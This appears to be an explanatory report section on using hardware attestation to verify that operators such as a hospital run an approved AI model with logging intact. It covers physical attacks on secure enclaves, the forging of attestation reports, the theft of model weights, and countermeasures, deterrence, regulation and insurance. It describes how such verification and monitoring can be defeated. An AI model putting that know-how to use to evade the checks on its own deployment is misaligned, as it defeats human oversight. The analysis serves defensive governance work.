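### Designed for customers of cloud companies

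Chip makers designed confidential virtual machines for businesses that rent cloud servers and worry about hackers or a dishonest administrator. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that the makers assume an attacker may control all the software on the host. Encrypted memory also protects against a thief who removes the memory and reads it elsewhere. The makers do not try to defend against attackers who tamper with the hardware of a running server, and rely on the cloud company to keep them out.

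Large cloud companies are good at physically securing their hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. A cloud company also has little to gain from attacking its own customers and would risk losing a great deal of business if it did.

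The hospital, by contrast, has unlimited time with its own machine and nobody watching.

### What physical access makes possible

From September 2025, researchers disclosed several cheap ways to defeat enclaves on servers that an attacker can physically reach.

| Finding | Cost of equipment | Access needed | Enclaves affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Physical | Intel and AMD server enclaves |
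| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical, for under 45 minutes | Intel SGX on older servers |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical, for about 15 minutes | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on current servers |
| DDRop | Under $200 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

According to The Hacker News, a DDRop attacker already controls the server's software, and a hospital's administrators have that control.

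TEE.fail matters most for AI. The Georgia Tech and Purdue University researchers who discovered it said that in some cases they had extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines with trusted status, according to The Hacker News (2025). They used a key from an Intel machine to produce a report full of nonsensical measurements, and Intel's checking system gave it the highest trust rating. SecurityWeek reports that stolen keys could also be used to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads with no enclave.

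A hospital with such a key could respond to the provider's nonce with the approved measurement while running an ordinary server. The provider would then release the key to the weights, and the hospital could copy the weights, leave answers out of the log and add a third tool without the verifier detecting any of it.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) names Intel's SGX and TDX as designs whose report-signing keys are exposed in this way. AMD's signing key stays inside its secure processor, which limits the damage somewhat, but the attack still exposes secrets inside the protected virtual machine. In the hospital's case, those would probably include the weights and the private key that signs log entries. The hospital could then forge entries without forging a hardware report.

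The effect on a regulator's confidence depends on how many operators would forge their reports. In the earlier example with 1,000 operators, an operator with a valid report under the strict scheme had about a 0.2% chance of being in breach. If 20 of the 100 breaching operators forged their reports, the regulator would receive about 22 valid reports from breaching operators instead of two, and that chance would rise to 2.4%. If all 100 did so, it would be about 10%, roughly the same as before the regulator required reports.

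An administrator who only wants to add a tool for the doctors would probably look for an unmeasured settings file first. Stealing the weights is a stronger motive for a hardware attack, since $1,000 is trivial compared with the value of a leading model. The Ritual review points out that several people would know about a hardware attack in a guarded data centre, and any of them could talk. In a hospital, the attack might need only one technician on a night shift.

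### The makers' replies

In a short notice about TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation because it considers physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP. AMD responds the same way to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. According to the Ritual review, Intel also considers such attacks out of scope and did not list TEE.fail in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

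Intel and AMD could not easily fix existing chips, because the weakness lies in how the hardware encrypts memory, which no software update can change. Battering RAM says a defence would require a fundamental redesign, The Hacker News (2025) reports. The companies had left out one kind of check to protect larger memories. Sakurai notes that an older version of SGX for consumer PCs resisted these attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. A hospital that buys servers today will therefore have the weakness for as long as it keeps them.

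Makers sometimes mitigate attacks that they consider "out of scope". AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns another attack that requires physical access, and AMD released firmware mitigations for it in December 2025 as an extra precaution. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, from April 2026, covers a weakness that an administrator could exploit with software alone, and lists firmware fixes for processors including the older EPYC 7003 series.

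When a firmware update fixes a flaw, a verifier can raise the minimum version it accepts. This does not help against TEE.fail, because fully updated machines are also vulnerable. The makers' position is reasonable for the product they sell, but it would be a mistake to rely on that product alone to check on the owner of the building.

### Proof that a machine is in a known data centre

An attestation report identifies the chip and the software but not the location. When the Ritual review appeared, anyone could download the firmware that Google uses for its confidential virtual machines, run it on a server in a basement and get an Intel report that looked just like one from a Google data centre.

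Rezabek and colleagues propose a remedy called Data Center Execution Assurance. It combines the processor's report with one from a TPM, the separate measuring chip, which the data centre's owner has certified:

1. The TPM signs measurements of the host's software and of the virtual machine as it starts.
2. The processor signs its own report, which includes measurements of the same virtual machine.
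3. The verifier checks the processor's certificates back to Intel and the TPM's back to the cloud company.
4. It then compares the measurements, and checks that both reports came from the same physical machine.

The last step stops an operator from combining a genuine processor report from a machine in its basement with a genuine TPM report from a data centre. Rezabek and colleagues built this on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. They could not do the same with AMD's processors, which lack comparable registers for recording software loaded after launch. The TPM also has weaknesses, and Sakurai cites an earlier attack on TPMs that required no physical access.

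The scheme assumes that the data centre is a disinterested third party. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the owner would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking a customer's server. If the link between the two reports fails, the customer still has an enclave's usual protection.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared, append-only registry that matches processors to physical locations. A majority of members must approve each new entry. At the time of the Ritual review, people still had to witness each processor in person, which doesn't scale well, and nobody outside the alliance could search the registry. The registry's reliability depends on the witnesses being honest and on nobody moving the server after they leave.

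One reader of the review objected that its first half explains why nobody should trust enclaves and its second half recommends a few big cloud companies. The author replied that enclaves fail when the attacker physically has the machine, and that a cloud company's endorsement shows that the attacker doesn't. The author conceded that this does not help against a government that can pressure the cloud company.

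Proof of location would be useless if the hospital kept the server in its own basement. It would have to put the server in somebody else's data centre, where hospital staff could manage the machine remotely but not open it. The hospital wanted to keep patient records away from outside companies, and the enclave would help by preventing the data centre's staff from reading the records through software. But the hospital would then have to trust those staff not to attack the hardware, as the provider now has to trust the hospital.

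### Approved processors and a second signature

A simpler precaution is to keep a list of approved processors. Each server processor has a unique identifier, which its maker ties to the signing key. The provider could record the identifier of the hospital's processor before delivery and reject reports from any other. The hospital could then no longer buy a second server, steal its key and pass that server off as the approved one. It could still attack the approved server, so the list helps only if nobody untrustworthy has physical access to the listed servers.

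A list also works better if an organisation other than the chip maker signs for each machine. AMD's signing key for cloud companies does this to some extent. It hides the individual chip, but its certificate shows which company's machine produced the report. A hospital or a regulator probably could not get such a key. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign for a machine, but cover only Intel's designs.

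Sakurai's TEE Anchor extends the idea to Intel, AMD and Arm:

1. An organisation checks a machine's report or certificates and extracts the chip's identifier.
2. It signs a certificate containing that identifier and publishes it.
3. A verifier checks the machine's attestation report in the usual way.
4. It then checks the organisation's certificate, and confirms that the identifier matches the one in the chip maker's evidence.

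The certificate covers the chip's identifier rather than its signing key, because the key changes with every firmware update. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, the additional check took about 5 milliseconds. The method also gives some protection against stolen keys, because a key taken from a server in a garage is still tied to that server's identifier and cannot match one that the organisation has signed.

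Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot reach the organisation's own machines, and leaves the organisation to deal with poor management and tampering before delivery. It therefore matters who signs. If the hospital signed for its own server, the provider would learn only that the server belonged to the hospital. A useful signature would have to come from someone who controls access to the machine, such as the data centre's owner, or a provider that has sealed the server and inspects the seals.

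If a key is stolen, someone has to revoke it. The chip maker can do this, but only after someone reports the theft, and the maker may take time to act. Under TEE Anchor, the organisation can revoke its own certificate immediately. Intel's scheme also allows recovery, because resetting the machine gives it a new identity and invalidates old endorsements.

Revocation works only if somebody notices the theft, and a forged report looks just like a genuine one. The provider might notice the same chip requesting keys from two network addresses. It could also let each endorsement expire after three months unless an inspector has re-examined the machine, so that an undetected theft would not remain useful for years.

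### Several makers, or open designs

A verifier could also demand evidence from more than one maker, so that a thief would need to break several products, but this helps only if the products fail independently. The hospital's server already needs valid reports from both a processor and an NVIDIA GPU, yet TEE.fail undermined the GPU's protection through the processor. It also worked against both Intel and AMD processors, which share a weakness.

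The Ritual review also distinguishes between detecting altered answers and keeping data secret. Suppose three companies run the same model on different makers' hardware and compare their answers. If one company changes an answer, the other two will expose it, so each additional honest company improves the chance of detecting tampering. But every machine holds the hospital's weights and the patient's records, so each additional machine also makes theft easier, because a thief needs to break into only one.

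Open hardware would address the problem more directly. The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to produce chips that have published designs and that outsiders can inspect without destroying them. Each chip would derive its signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it, and probing tends to destroy those variations. The signing component alone is planned to take four years, and a complete enclave still needs a feasibility study. Users of a finished chip would still have to assume that the factory built the published design and that inspection would reveal any difference.

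### Trusting the chip maker

Even if a server were perfectly guarded, the verifier would still have to trust the chip maker, which certifies the signing keys. Sakurai states that the maker knows either the key or the secret from which it is derived. AMD itself manages the secrets for its cloud-company keys. A dishonest maker, or a government that obtained the secrets, could therefore sign a report for any software on any machine.

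The United States government uses national security letters to demand records while forbidding the recipient to tell anyone. It issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The Ritual review speculates that one letter could make a cloud company intercept a customer's encrypted data and another could make the chip maker hand over the keys. It gives no example of this happening, and a demand for signing keys would go well beyond an ordinary request for records.

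A hospital's regulator can probably accept this risk, since Intel and AMD have no obvious reason to help a hospital hide a third tool. Two rival governments could not accept it. If the United States and China agreed not to run a certain kind of model, Chinese inspectors would have to rely on keys that American companies certify, and American inspectors would have the same problem with Chinese chips.

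Inspecting the chips would not prove that they can be trusted. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an experiment in which researchers hid a malicious change in a chip without adding circuits or altering its layout. Even an electron microscope would have had difficulty finding it. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, but by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

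### Which mechanisms survive a dishonest operator

In September 2026, Ansari rated twenty mechanisms, including attestation and its alternatives. Fifteen already have a commercial basis, including usage records, rate limits and output filters. Attestation of the enclave that runs a model is not yet among them, because the major providers do not offer it through their ordinary services.

Ansari also rated each of the twenty mechanisms against dishonest developers, deployers, users and people who retrain a model, at three levels of resources. The table shows how many were adequate against users and deployers.

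| Adversary's resources | Adequate against a dishonest user | Adequate against a dishonest deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| State-level | 3 | 0 |

Most of these mechanisms run on a provider's platform, and a deployer with its own servers can avoid it. Against a state-level deployer, Ansari rated 17 mechanisms inadequate and three partly effective: enclave attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits. A state cannot forge a sound signature, but it might compromise the maker's keys. Rate limits have some value because a deployer that wants to operate at commercial scale may need the provider's platform.

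Enclave attestation and signed tool calls are also the two mechanisms that Ansari considers adequate against a deployer with medium resources. For attestation, that seems generous if the deployer owns the building, given the attacks that are possible with $1,000 of equipment. The rating also assumes that providers will turn the technology into a finished product. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings and gave the same score for five.

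### Checking without trusted chips

Cankaya's design is meant for the state-level case, and recommends that researchers stop trying to build complex chips that rival states can both trust. It assumes that the state under inspection wants to run forbidden work secretly, and that the inspecting state wants to steal the other's models and data. The design records network traffic and checks random samples of it later:

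1. Fibre splitters copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. A simple device called a network tap hashes the copy without interpreting it.
2. Both states receive the hashes. The inspected state recomputes them to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else, and keeps the original traffic.
3. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random. The inspected state must feed the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre.
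4. Each state supplies one of these computers and a third party supplies another. All three reconstruct the request, run the declared model again and compare the result with the recorded answer.
5. If the computers agree, they release a short verdict, which both states can see.

The hashes prevent the inspected state from changing its account after step 2. Each state relies on its own computer, so neither has to trust the other's. Both need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as the splitters, which contain no electronics that could hide a program. A state can even do the heavy computation on GPUs it doesn't trust, by giving them the question but withholding the recorded answer they must reproduce, so that they can't copy it.

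Cankaya proposes that the inspected state should record the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests the server processed together, so that the results can match exactly. Of these, only the number of requests changes during normal operation. With this information, another computer can imitate the original rounding, as Cankaya has demonstrated on Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

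Random checks can deter cheating without catching every case. A state should be deterred if:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If the state would lose twice as much by getting caught as it hopes to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 50% is enough to deter it. If 1% of the recorded work broke the rules, 100 random checks would be enough, because the sampling formula used for the hospital's log gives a 63% chance of finding at least one violation.

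These figures apply only to work whose traffic passes through a tap. To prevent hidden connections, the inspecting state would need guards or cameras, wiring checks, and radio and sound sensors. Cankaya wants to limit secret channels to less than a kilobit per second, since blocking them completely is much harder. The two states would also need an agreed way to investigate mismatches, because a random hardware error can look like cheating.

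Cankaya aims for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and can be installed within weeks or months. Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya published the draft to invite criticism. It is not yet clear whether inspectors could account for all the ordinary traffic in a data centre, such as file transfers and remote logins.

A hospital would not accept permanent guards from its AI provider, but it could adopt random re-runs. A computer in the hospital that the provider trusts could open random log entries and rerun them on the approved model. This would expose a substituted model even if the hospital had forged its attestation reports, but it would not reveal a stolen copy of the weights.

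### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

As a fallback, Cankaya proposes replacing the isolated computers with zero-knowledge proofs if the technology matures. These proofs let one party show another that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data used in it. The hospital could prove that the approved model produced a particular answer without showing the regulator the weights or the patient's record. A stolen chip key would not help the hospital forge the proof, because the proof's security depends on mathematics.

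Producing these proofs takes a lot of computation. Cankaya cites ZKML, which took about an hour on 128 processor cores with a terabyte of memory to produce a proof for a model with only 81 million parameters. A later system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a Llama model with 13 billion parameters.

Suppose the hospital used that small model and needed one such proof for each of its 40,000 daily answers:

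40,000 × 803 seconds = about 32 million seconds of GPU time a day

32 million ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 372 GPUs

Proving a random sample of 300 answers would take one GPU about 67 hours, which is practical for a monthly check. With zkLLM, proving time grows roughly with the square root of the model's size, so a model 100 times larger would take about ten times as long if the trend continued. It would also need far more memory than one A100 has.

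These proofs work with whole numbers, while GPUs use rounded decimals, so a proven answer can differ slightly from the one the doctor received. The leading systems for language models also require developers to publish the model's architecture, which many would refuse to do. A proof covers only the calculation it describes, so it would not reveal a copied model on another server. Ansari found no major provider offering such proofs and put them in a category that needs roughly five to ten years of research.

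## What regulators, insurers and providers gain over audits and penalties

Even a hospital that could cheat may keep its conditions if the penalty is large enough. The deterrence rule for rival states applies to it too:

p × F > g

A penalty deters a breach only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the operator's gain, and the penalty cannot exceed what the operator can pay. If a breach would be worth $2 million to a hospital group that could pay at most $20 million, the chance of detection has to be above 10%.

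An auditor who spends 12 days a year at the hospital has only about a 3% chance of being there on the day of a one-day breach:

12 ÷ 365 = 3.3%

3.3% × $20 million = about $660,000

The hospital would gain $2 million and expect to lose $660,000, so the audit does not deter it. The auditor could raise the chance of detection by spreading out the 12 audit days. If they all fall in one visit at a random time of year, a breach must last 26 days for that chance to pass 10%. With 12 separate surprise visits, it must last only four days, but some breaches, such as deleting a log entry, take seconds.

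A state can save money by inspecting less and fining more, an idea that Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace to the economist Gary Becker in 1968. This stops working when the offender can't afford the fine. With a 3.3% chance of detection, a deterrent fine would have to exceed $61 million, three times what the hospital can pay. And if every fine is set at the maximum, a missing log entry carries the same fine as stealing the weights, so the fine gives an operator that has already omitted an entry no reason to avoid stealing the weights.

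Attestation raises p instead. Under the strict scheme described earlier, a breaching operator gets a valid report 2% of the time, so p is 98% and the expected penalty is $19.6 million. Even the leaky scheme, with p at 50%, gives an expected penalty of $10 million, five times the gain.

That makes a mediocre scheme look better than it is. For an administrator who knows about an unmeasured settings file, p falls back to the auditor's 3.3%.

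False alarms weaken deterrence too. Polinsky and Shavell explain that an operator that may be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating. In the strict scheme, 1% of reports from compliant operators fail by mistake. Suppose the regulator demands a report every day and imposes the full $20 million fine the first time one fails in a year. If the mistakes are independent:

| The hospital's behaviour | Chance of at least one failed report | Expected fine |
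|---|---|---|
| Keeps the condition all year | 1 − 0.99^365 = 97.4% | $19.5 million |
| Breaches it for one day | 1 − 0.99^364 × 0.02 = 99.9% | $20.0 million |

A one-day breach adds only about $500,000 to the expected fine, so a breach worth $2 million is still profitable. The evidence is good, but the regulator has wasted it by punishing failed reports automatically. A failed report should lead to an inquiry, and the regulator should impose a fine only if the inquiry finds a breach.

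### Suing afterwards or regulating beforehand

Society can also leave safety to lawsuits. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether this works better than regulating in advance:

- **Knowledge.** Liability suits activities whose risks the people involved understand better than an authority does. The hospital knows its patients and the provider knows the model, so this favours liability.
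- **Ability to pay.** If the weights leaked, the damage could far exceed everything the hospital owns. This favours regulation.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** A patient who receives the wrong dose may never learn that a model recommended it. This also favours regulation.
- **Administrative costs.** Courts deal only with cases where something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

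Shavell concluded that activities that seriously endanger health or the environment ought to be directly regulated. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers sometimes escape paying.

Attestation would affect two of the four factors. A log bound to the attested machine would show a patient's lawyer what the model recommended, so the hospital would be less likely to escape a lawsuit. Automatic reports would also make supervision cheaper. But attestation would not help a hospital pay for a leak it cannot afford.

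Because an operator can pay only so much, there is also reason to punish the dangerous act instead of waiting for harm. Suppose each day without logging has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hiding an error that costs $50 million. A penalty for the harm would have to be $50 million, which the hospital does not have. A penalty for each unlogged day need only be $50,000, the average harm, if every such day is detected, or about $1.5 million if the chance of detection is 3.3%. The hospital could pay either amount. Polinsky and Shavell note that acts are sometimes harder to detect than harm, as when a driver speeds but hits nobody. Without attestation, unlogged days are similarly hard to detect, because nothing visible happens on most of them.

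### What an auditor can see

Most penalties should depend on intent, which an attestation report cannot show. If an administrator adds a third tool, the measurement changes in the same way whether they wanted to help the doctors, made a mistake or planned to steal records. An auditor can question the administrator, read their e-mails and compare their account with what colleagues say.

Attestation also cannot show whether staff understand what they are doing. A doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading it produces the same log as one who checks each dose. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends looking for a named reviewer with authority to intervene, a trigger for intervening, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An auditor could also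 introduce an error deliberately and see whether anyone catches it.

The condition itself may be wrong. The provider may have approved a drug-interaction checker with an outdated database, or required a log that nobody reads. The reports would still be valid, because attestation checks only whether the server matches the approved configuration.

An auditor might also notice problems that nobody had thought to look for, while attestation checks only for what its designers chose to measure. Polinsky and Shavell call the broader kind of detection general enforcement, as when a police officer at the roadside can catch people speeding, running a red light or dropping litter.

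Auditors are scarce, however. Sending one to each of 1,000 operators for 12 days a year would take 12,000 working days, or about 55 full-time auditors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says hardware checks have the advantage of not depending on an auditor's capacity to oversee deployments, which it expects to become larger and more numerous. Under the strict scheme, 107 of the 1,000 operators would fail. Visiting only those would take about six auditors, who would have more time to examine what attestation cannot verify.

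### Regulators and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but many of its duties apply later. Under the Act, the hospital is a "deployer". The "provider" is whoever supplies a finished AI system under its own name. The hospital could be the provider if it built the system around someone else's model.

The Act imposes three main logging duties, all for systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Providers must keep the logs they control (*Article 19*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Deployers must do the same for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (*Article 26*, European Commission).

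None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by existing product-safety laws. Software that advises doctors on treatment would probably count as a medical device and so belong to the second group. If the hospital installs its system before the 2028 date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

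The duties are also weaker than the hospital's logging condition. Article 12 requires logs of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, and it specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. The three articles do not require signatures or proof that a log is complete. A hospital could comply by keeping an ordinary text file that its administrators can edit.

Attestation would therefore add evidence that the approved logging program was running, and an outside log could show that nobody had altered the entries. IAPP finds that most mid-market companies have a record-keeping policy but often cannot prove that it covers the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The outside log might help here too, because a regulator that had received signed roots from the hospital's log for six months would at least know that the log existed.

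Because fines are capped, deterrence depends on how likely a breach is to be detected. A deployer that neglects its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the cap is the lower of the two, and the July regulation extended this to slightly larger ones. A private hospital in that category with a turnover of €100 million would face a fine of at most €3 million. To deter a breach worth €2 million to the hospital, the authority would need to detect it more than 67% of the time, and no realistic schedule of visits would do that for a breach lasting one day.

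### Inspectors inside the enclave

The Commission, through its AI Office, has stronger powers over companies that develop general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it demand documents and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply with the Act. That power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*. If the information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

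These articles apply to the model's provider, not the hospital. The July regulation also lets the AI Office enter premises, copy records and question staff, but mainly where one company makes both the model and the system built on it. It excludes AI systems related to products covered by the safety laws, so a national authority would normally supervise the hospital. The Commission could ask for the provider's record of released keys under Article 91 if it were relevant to the provider's own duties under the Act.

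An attested system could obstruct these inspections. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request the weights, the source code and access to the machines that host the model, and to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. The Commission can also require the provider to disable any logging that would record this access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

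A server with no remote login, whose software releases only logged answers, could not satisfy either request. The provider would have to build a second image for inspectors, with its own reference value. A dishonest hospital would want that image because it would run the model without keeping records. The provider should release its key only to machines set aside for the evaluation, and delete the reference value when the inspectors have finished.

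It is unclear whether any authority would accept an attestation report as proof that an operator complied with a condition. The AI Act's logging articles neither mention attestation nor rule it out. According to the UN board, recent laws and initiatives in the European Union, the United States and China rely on oversight bodies and on developers' reports about themselves. Ansari points out that the European threshold for the most powerful models, 10^25 operations, is based on the computing used to train a model and attaches no duty to running it, like its revoked American counterpart.

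The July regulation offers one possible way to introduce attestation. A company under investigation by the AI Office can offer commitments, which the Office can make legally binding. The Office can reopen the case if the company breaks them or gave misleading information. A company could commit to sending attestation reports, which would give the Office a reason to decide what a valid report must contain. A technical standard that listed attestation as one way of meeting Article 12 would reach many more operators, including the hospital.

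### Insurers

Cyber insurers commonly rely on a questionnaire that an executive of the customer signs, and they may not discover a wrong answer until the customer makes a claim. In July 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack in May. The company had stated that it required multi-factor authentication, which is proof of identity in addition to a password, for remote and administrative access. Travelers alleged that the company used it only to protect its firewall. In August both sides agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed, so the court did not rule on the allegation.

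Cancelling the policy protected Travelers, but it would not help a patient in a similar case. If a hospital lost its cover because it had falsely stated that it logged every output, the patient might win a lawsuit against a hospital that couldn't pay. Attestation would let the insurer check the statement before selling the policy and throughout the year. If a report failed, the insurer could warn the hospital then instead of disputing a claim months later.

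The benefit to an insurer depends on how well the evidence separates compliant customers from those in breach. Suppose a compliant hospital costs an insurer an average of $100,000 a year in claims and one in breach costs $1 million. As in the earlier example, 10% of hospitals are in breach.

| Evidence | Share in breach | Average cost of claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $190,000 |
| Valid report, leaky scheme | 5.3% | $148,000 |
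| Valid report, strict scheme | 0.2% | $102,000 |

With these invented figures, an insurer could reduce a hospital's premium by up to $88,000 a year for a valid report under the strict scheme, which would probably pay for much of the attestation. It could offer $42,000 under the leaky scheme. To set a real discount, the insurer would need to know how much more often hospitals that breach the conditions have accidents, and too few hospitals run attested models to provide that data.

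A complete log might also increase the insurer's costs. The insurer could use it to disprove some false claims, but a claimant could use it to prove that the model recommended the fatal dose and that a doctor accepted it. A liability insurer that considered only next year's payouts might prefer a hospital with poor records. One that also covered the provider against theft of the weights would care more about the enclave and the key log.

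Many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional cover. Other companies sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when a model performs worse than expected.

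Some of these insurers do ask for technical evidence. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, and AIUC ties its insurance to a standard that auditors check. Such tests can show how a system behaved during the test, but the customer could change its software the following week. Attestation could reveal such changes, although it is unclear whether any insurer asks for it yet. An insurer that did would have to say in the policy what happens after a failed report. If cover ended automatically, a missed software update could leave the hospital uninsured on the day of an accident.

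### Providers

A provider that sells access to a model running on someone else's servers normally relies on a contract. If the customer breaks the conditions, the provider can end the contract and sue for damages, but only after it discovers the breach. With attested key release, the provider can also withhold the key needed to decrypt the model if the servers fail attestation.

| | Ending the contract | Withholding the key |
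|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | After the provider learns of a breach and gives any required notice | At the next launch or renewal |
| What the provider must show | A breach, to a court if the hospital disputes it | Nothing, if the contract makes a valid report a condition of the key |
| Effect on weights already copied | None, but the provider can sue | None |
| If the provider is wrong | The hospital usually has time to object | The hospital may lose the model at once |

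Both remedies deter through the loss of future access, which works even against an operator with little money. If continued use of the model is worth V to the hospital, the test becomes:

p × (F + V) > g

Suppose V is $50 million. The $2 million breach now requires a detection chance of only 2.9% ($2 million ÷ $70 million), and the auditor's 12 days are just enough. A provider with valuable models may therefore need less evidence than a regulator, if the customer wants to keep using them honestly. An operator that has copied the weights no longer needs the provider, so its V is close to zero. The enclave condition therefore depends heavily on preventing a breach, while detecting one afterwards may be enough for a third tool.

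*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) addresses the related problem of letting outside evaluators test a developer's unreleased or closed model. It sorts the protections into technical, procedural and contractual measures and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. Its principles include giving each person the least access they need and limiting how long that access lasts. An expiring key can enforce a time limit that a contract only states.

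The hospital's contract could combine the two remedies. The provider would refuse a key to any server that had never passed attestation. If a server that had been running properly later failed attestation, the provider might give the hospital three days to explain before letting the key's lease expire, unless there was evidence of theft. The lawyers would need to agree on what counts as a failure, who pays for an emergency replacement and who decides disputes. Otherwise the provider could stop renewing the key during a price dispute and claim that the attestation reports looked suspicious.

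### The cost for small operators

A hospital group with confidential GPUs and its own engineers can absorb the extra cost of attestation. A village clinic may not have anyone who knows what a reference value is. The running costs are modest, but somebody has to review the software. The audit of WhatsApp's service took 12 engineer-weeks. At an assumed $300 an hour, that is:

12 weeks × 40 hours × $300 = $144,000

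A hundred clinics running the same image could share one such review for $1,440 each. The provider could maintain the image and publish each new reference value, so the clinics would have to do little besides install updates. Sharing would work less well if each clinic wanted its own tools, and an unmeasured file in the shared image would let all hundred clinics cheat. A clinic could also use a hosted model if it is willing to send patient records to an outside company.

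The UN board reports that expert estimates for developing hardware strong enough to satisfy rival states range from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility". A regulator of clinics does not need hardware that strong, but these estimates are a reason to doubt that a single system could serve everyone.

### Dependence on a few chip makers

If regulators or insurers required attestation, operators would have to buy processors from a handful of companies. Those companies certify the signing keys and can revoke them, so they would gain some control over who can run powerful models. They could also raise prices, or stop supporting a server that still works. The UN board says that a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and considers this concentration an advantage for verification because fewer companies have to cooperate. The concentration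 is also a risk for operators, such as hospitals, that want a choice of suppliers.

A regulator could limit this dependence by specifying what the evidence must show, without naming a product, and by accepting reports in a standard format. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which result to trust. Doing this in daily use would double or triple the hardware bill and give a thief more machines to attack. NVIDIA would also still be hard to avoid.

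### The machine's owner

Critics objected to this kind of technology long before anyone used it for AI. In the early 2000s a group of computer companies promoted "trusted computing", which put a measuring chip in ordinary PCs. The free-software activist Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing", because it protects a computer against its owner. Record companies could have used it to refuse a song to anyone without approved player software. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned that whoever controlled the system would gain enormous power, including the power to censor documents on other people's machines and to stop customers switching to a competitor.

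The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner who was physically present make the computer report whatever software they chose. This would restore the owner's privacy and choice, but make the reports worthless to everyone else. The companies refused. This conflict is unavoidable in the hospital's case, since the provider wants the reports because it does not trust the hospital's administrators.

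A better answer is that the hospital consents. It knows the conditions, can negotiate them and can confine the system to one server, whereas a person buying a PC had little choice. The hospital also keeps full control of its other computers and can run an open model on them. This answer would be much weaker if every useful medical model came with similar conditions, or if a law required attestation on all powerful chips.

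Anderson's worry about central control also applies to governments. A government could force a provider that renews the hospital's key every day to stop renewing it, so an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could affect even a model on the hospital's own server. A hospital outside the provider's country should ask for a longer lease or a key service run by a local company.

### False confidence

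Attestation could make safety worse if people relied on it too much. Suppose the regulator, reassured by the reports, cuts each hospital's audit from 12 days to four. Attestation would still almost certainly detect a breach that changes the measurement. But the chance of detecting a one-day breach through an unmeasured file would fall from 3.3% to 1.1%, and the expected penalty would fall from $660,000 to about $220,000, so operators would soon learn to choose breaches that attestation doesn't measure.

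Ready-made products may encourage this mistake. Ansari warns that technology can be in commercial use without providing enough assurance for governance, and a purchasing manager could easily mistake commercial use for sufficient assurance. The word "attested" on a certificate also sounds like a judgement about the whole system, when it may refer only to the firmware and the kernel.

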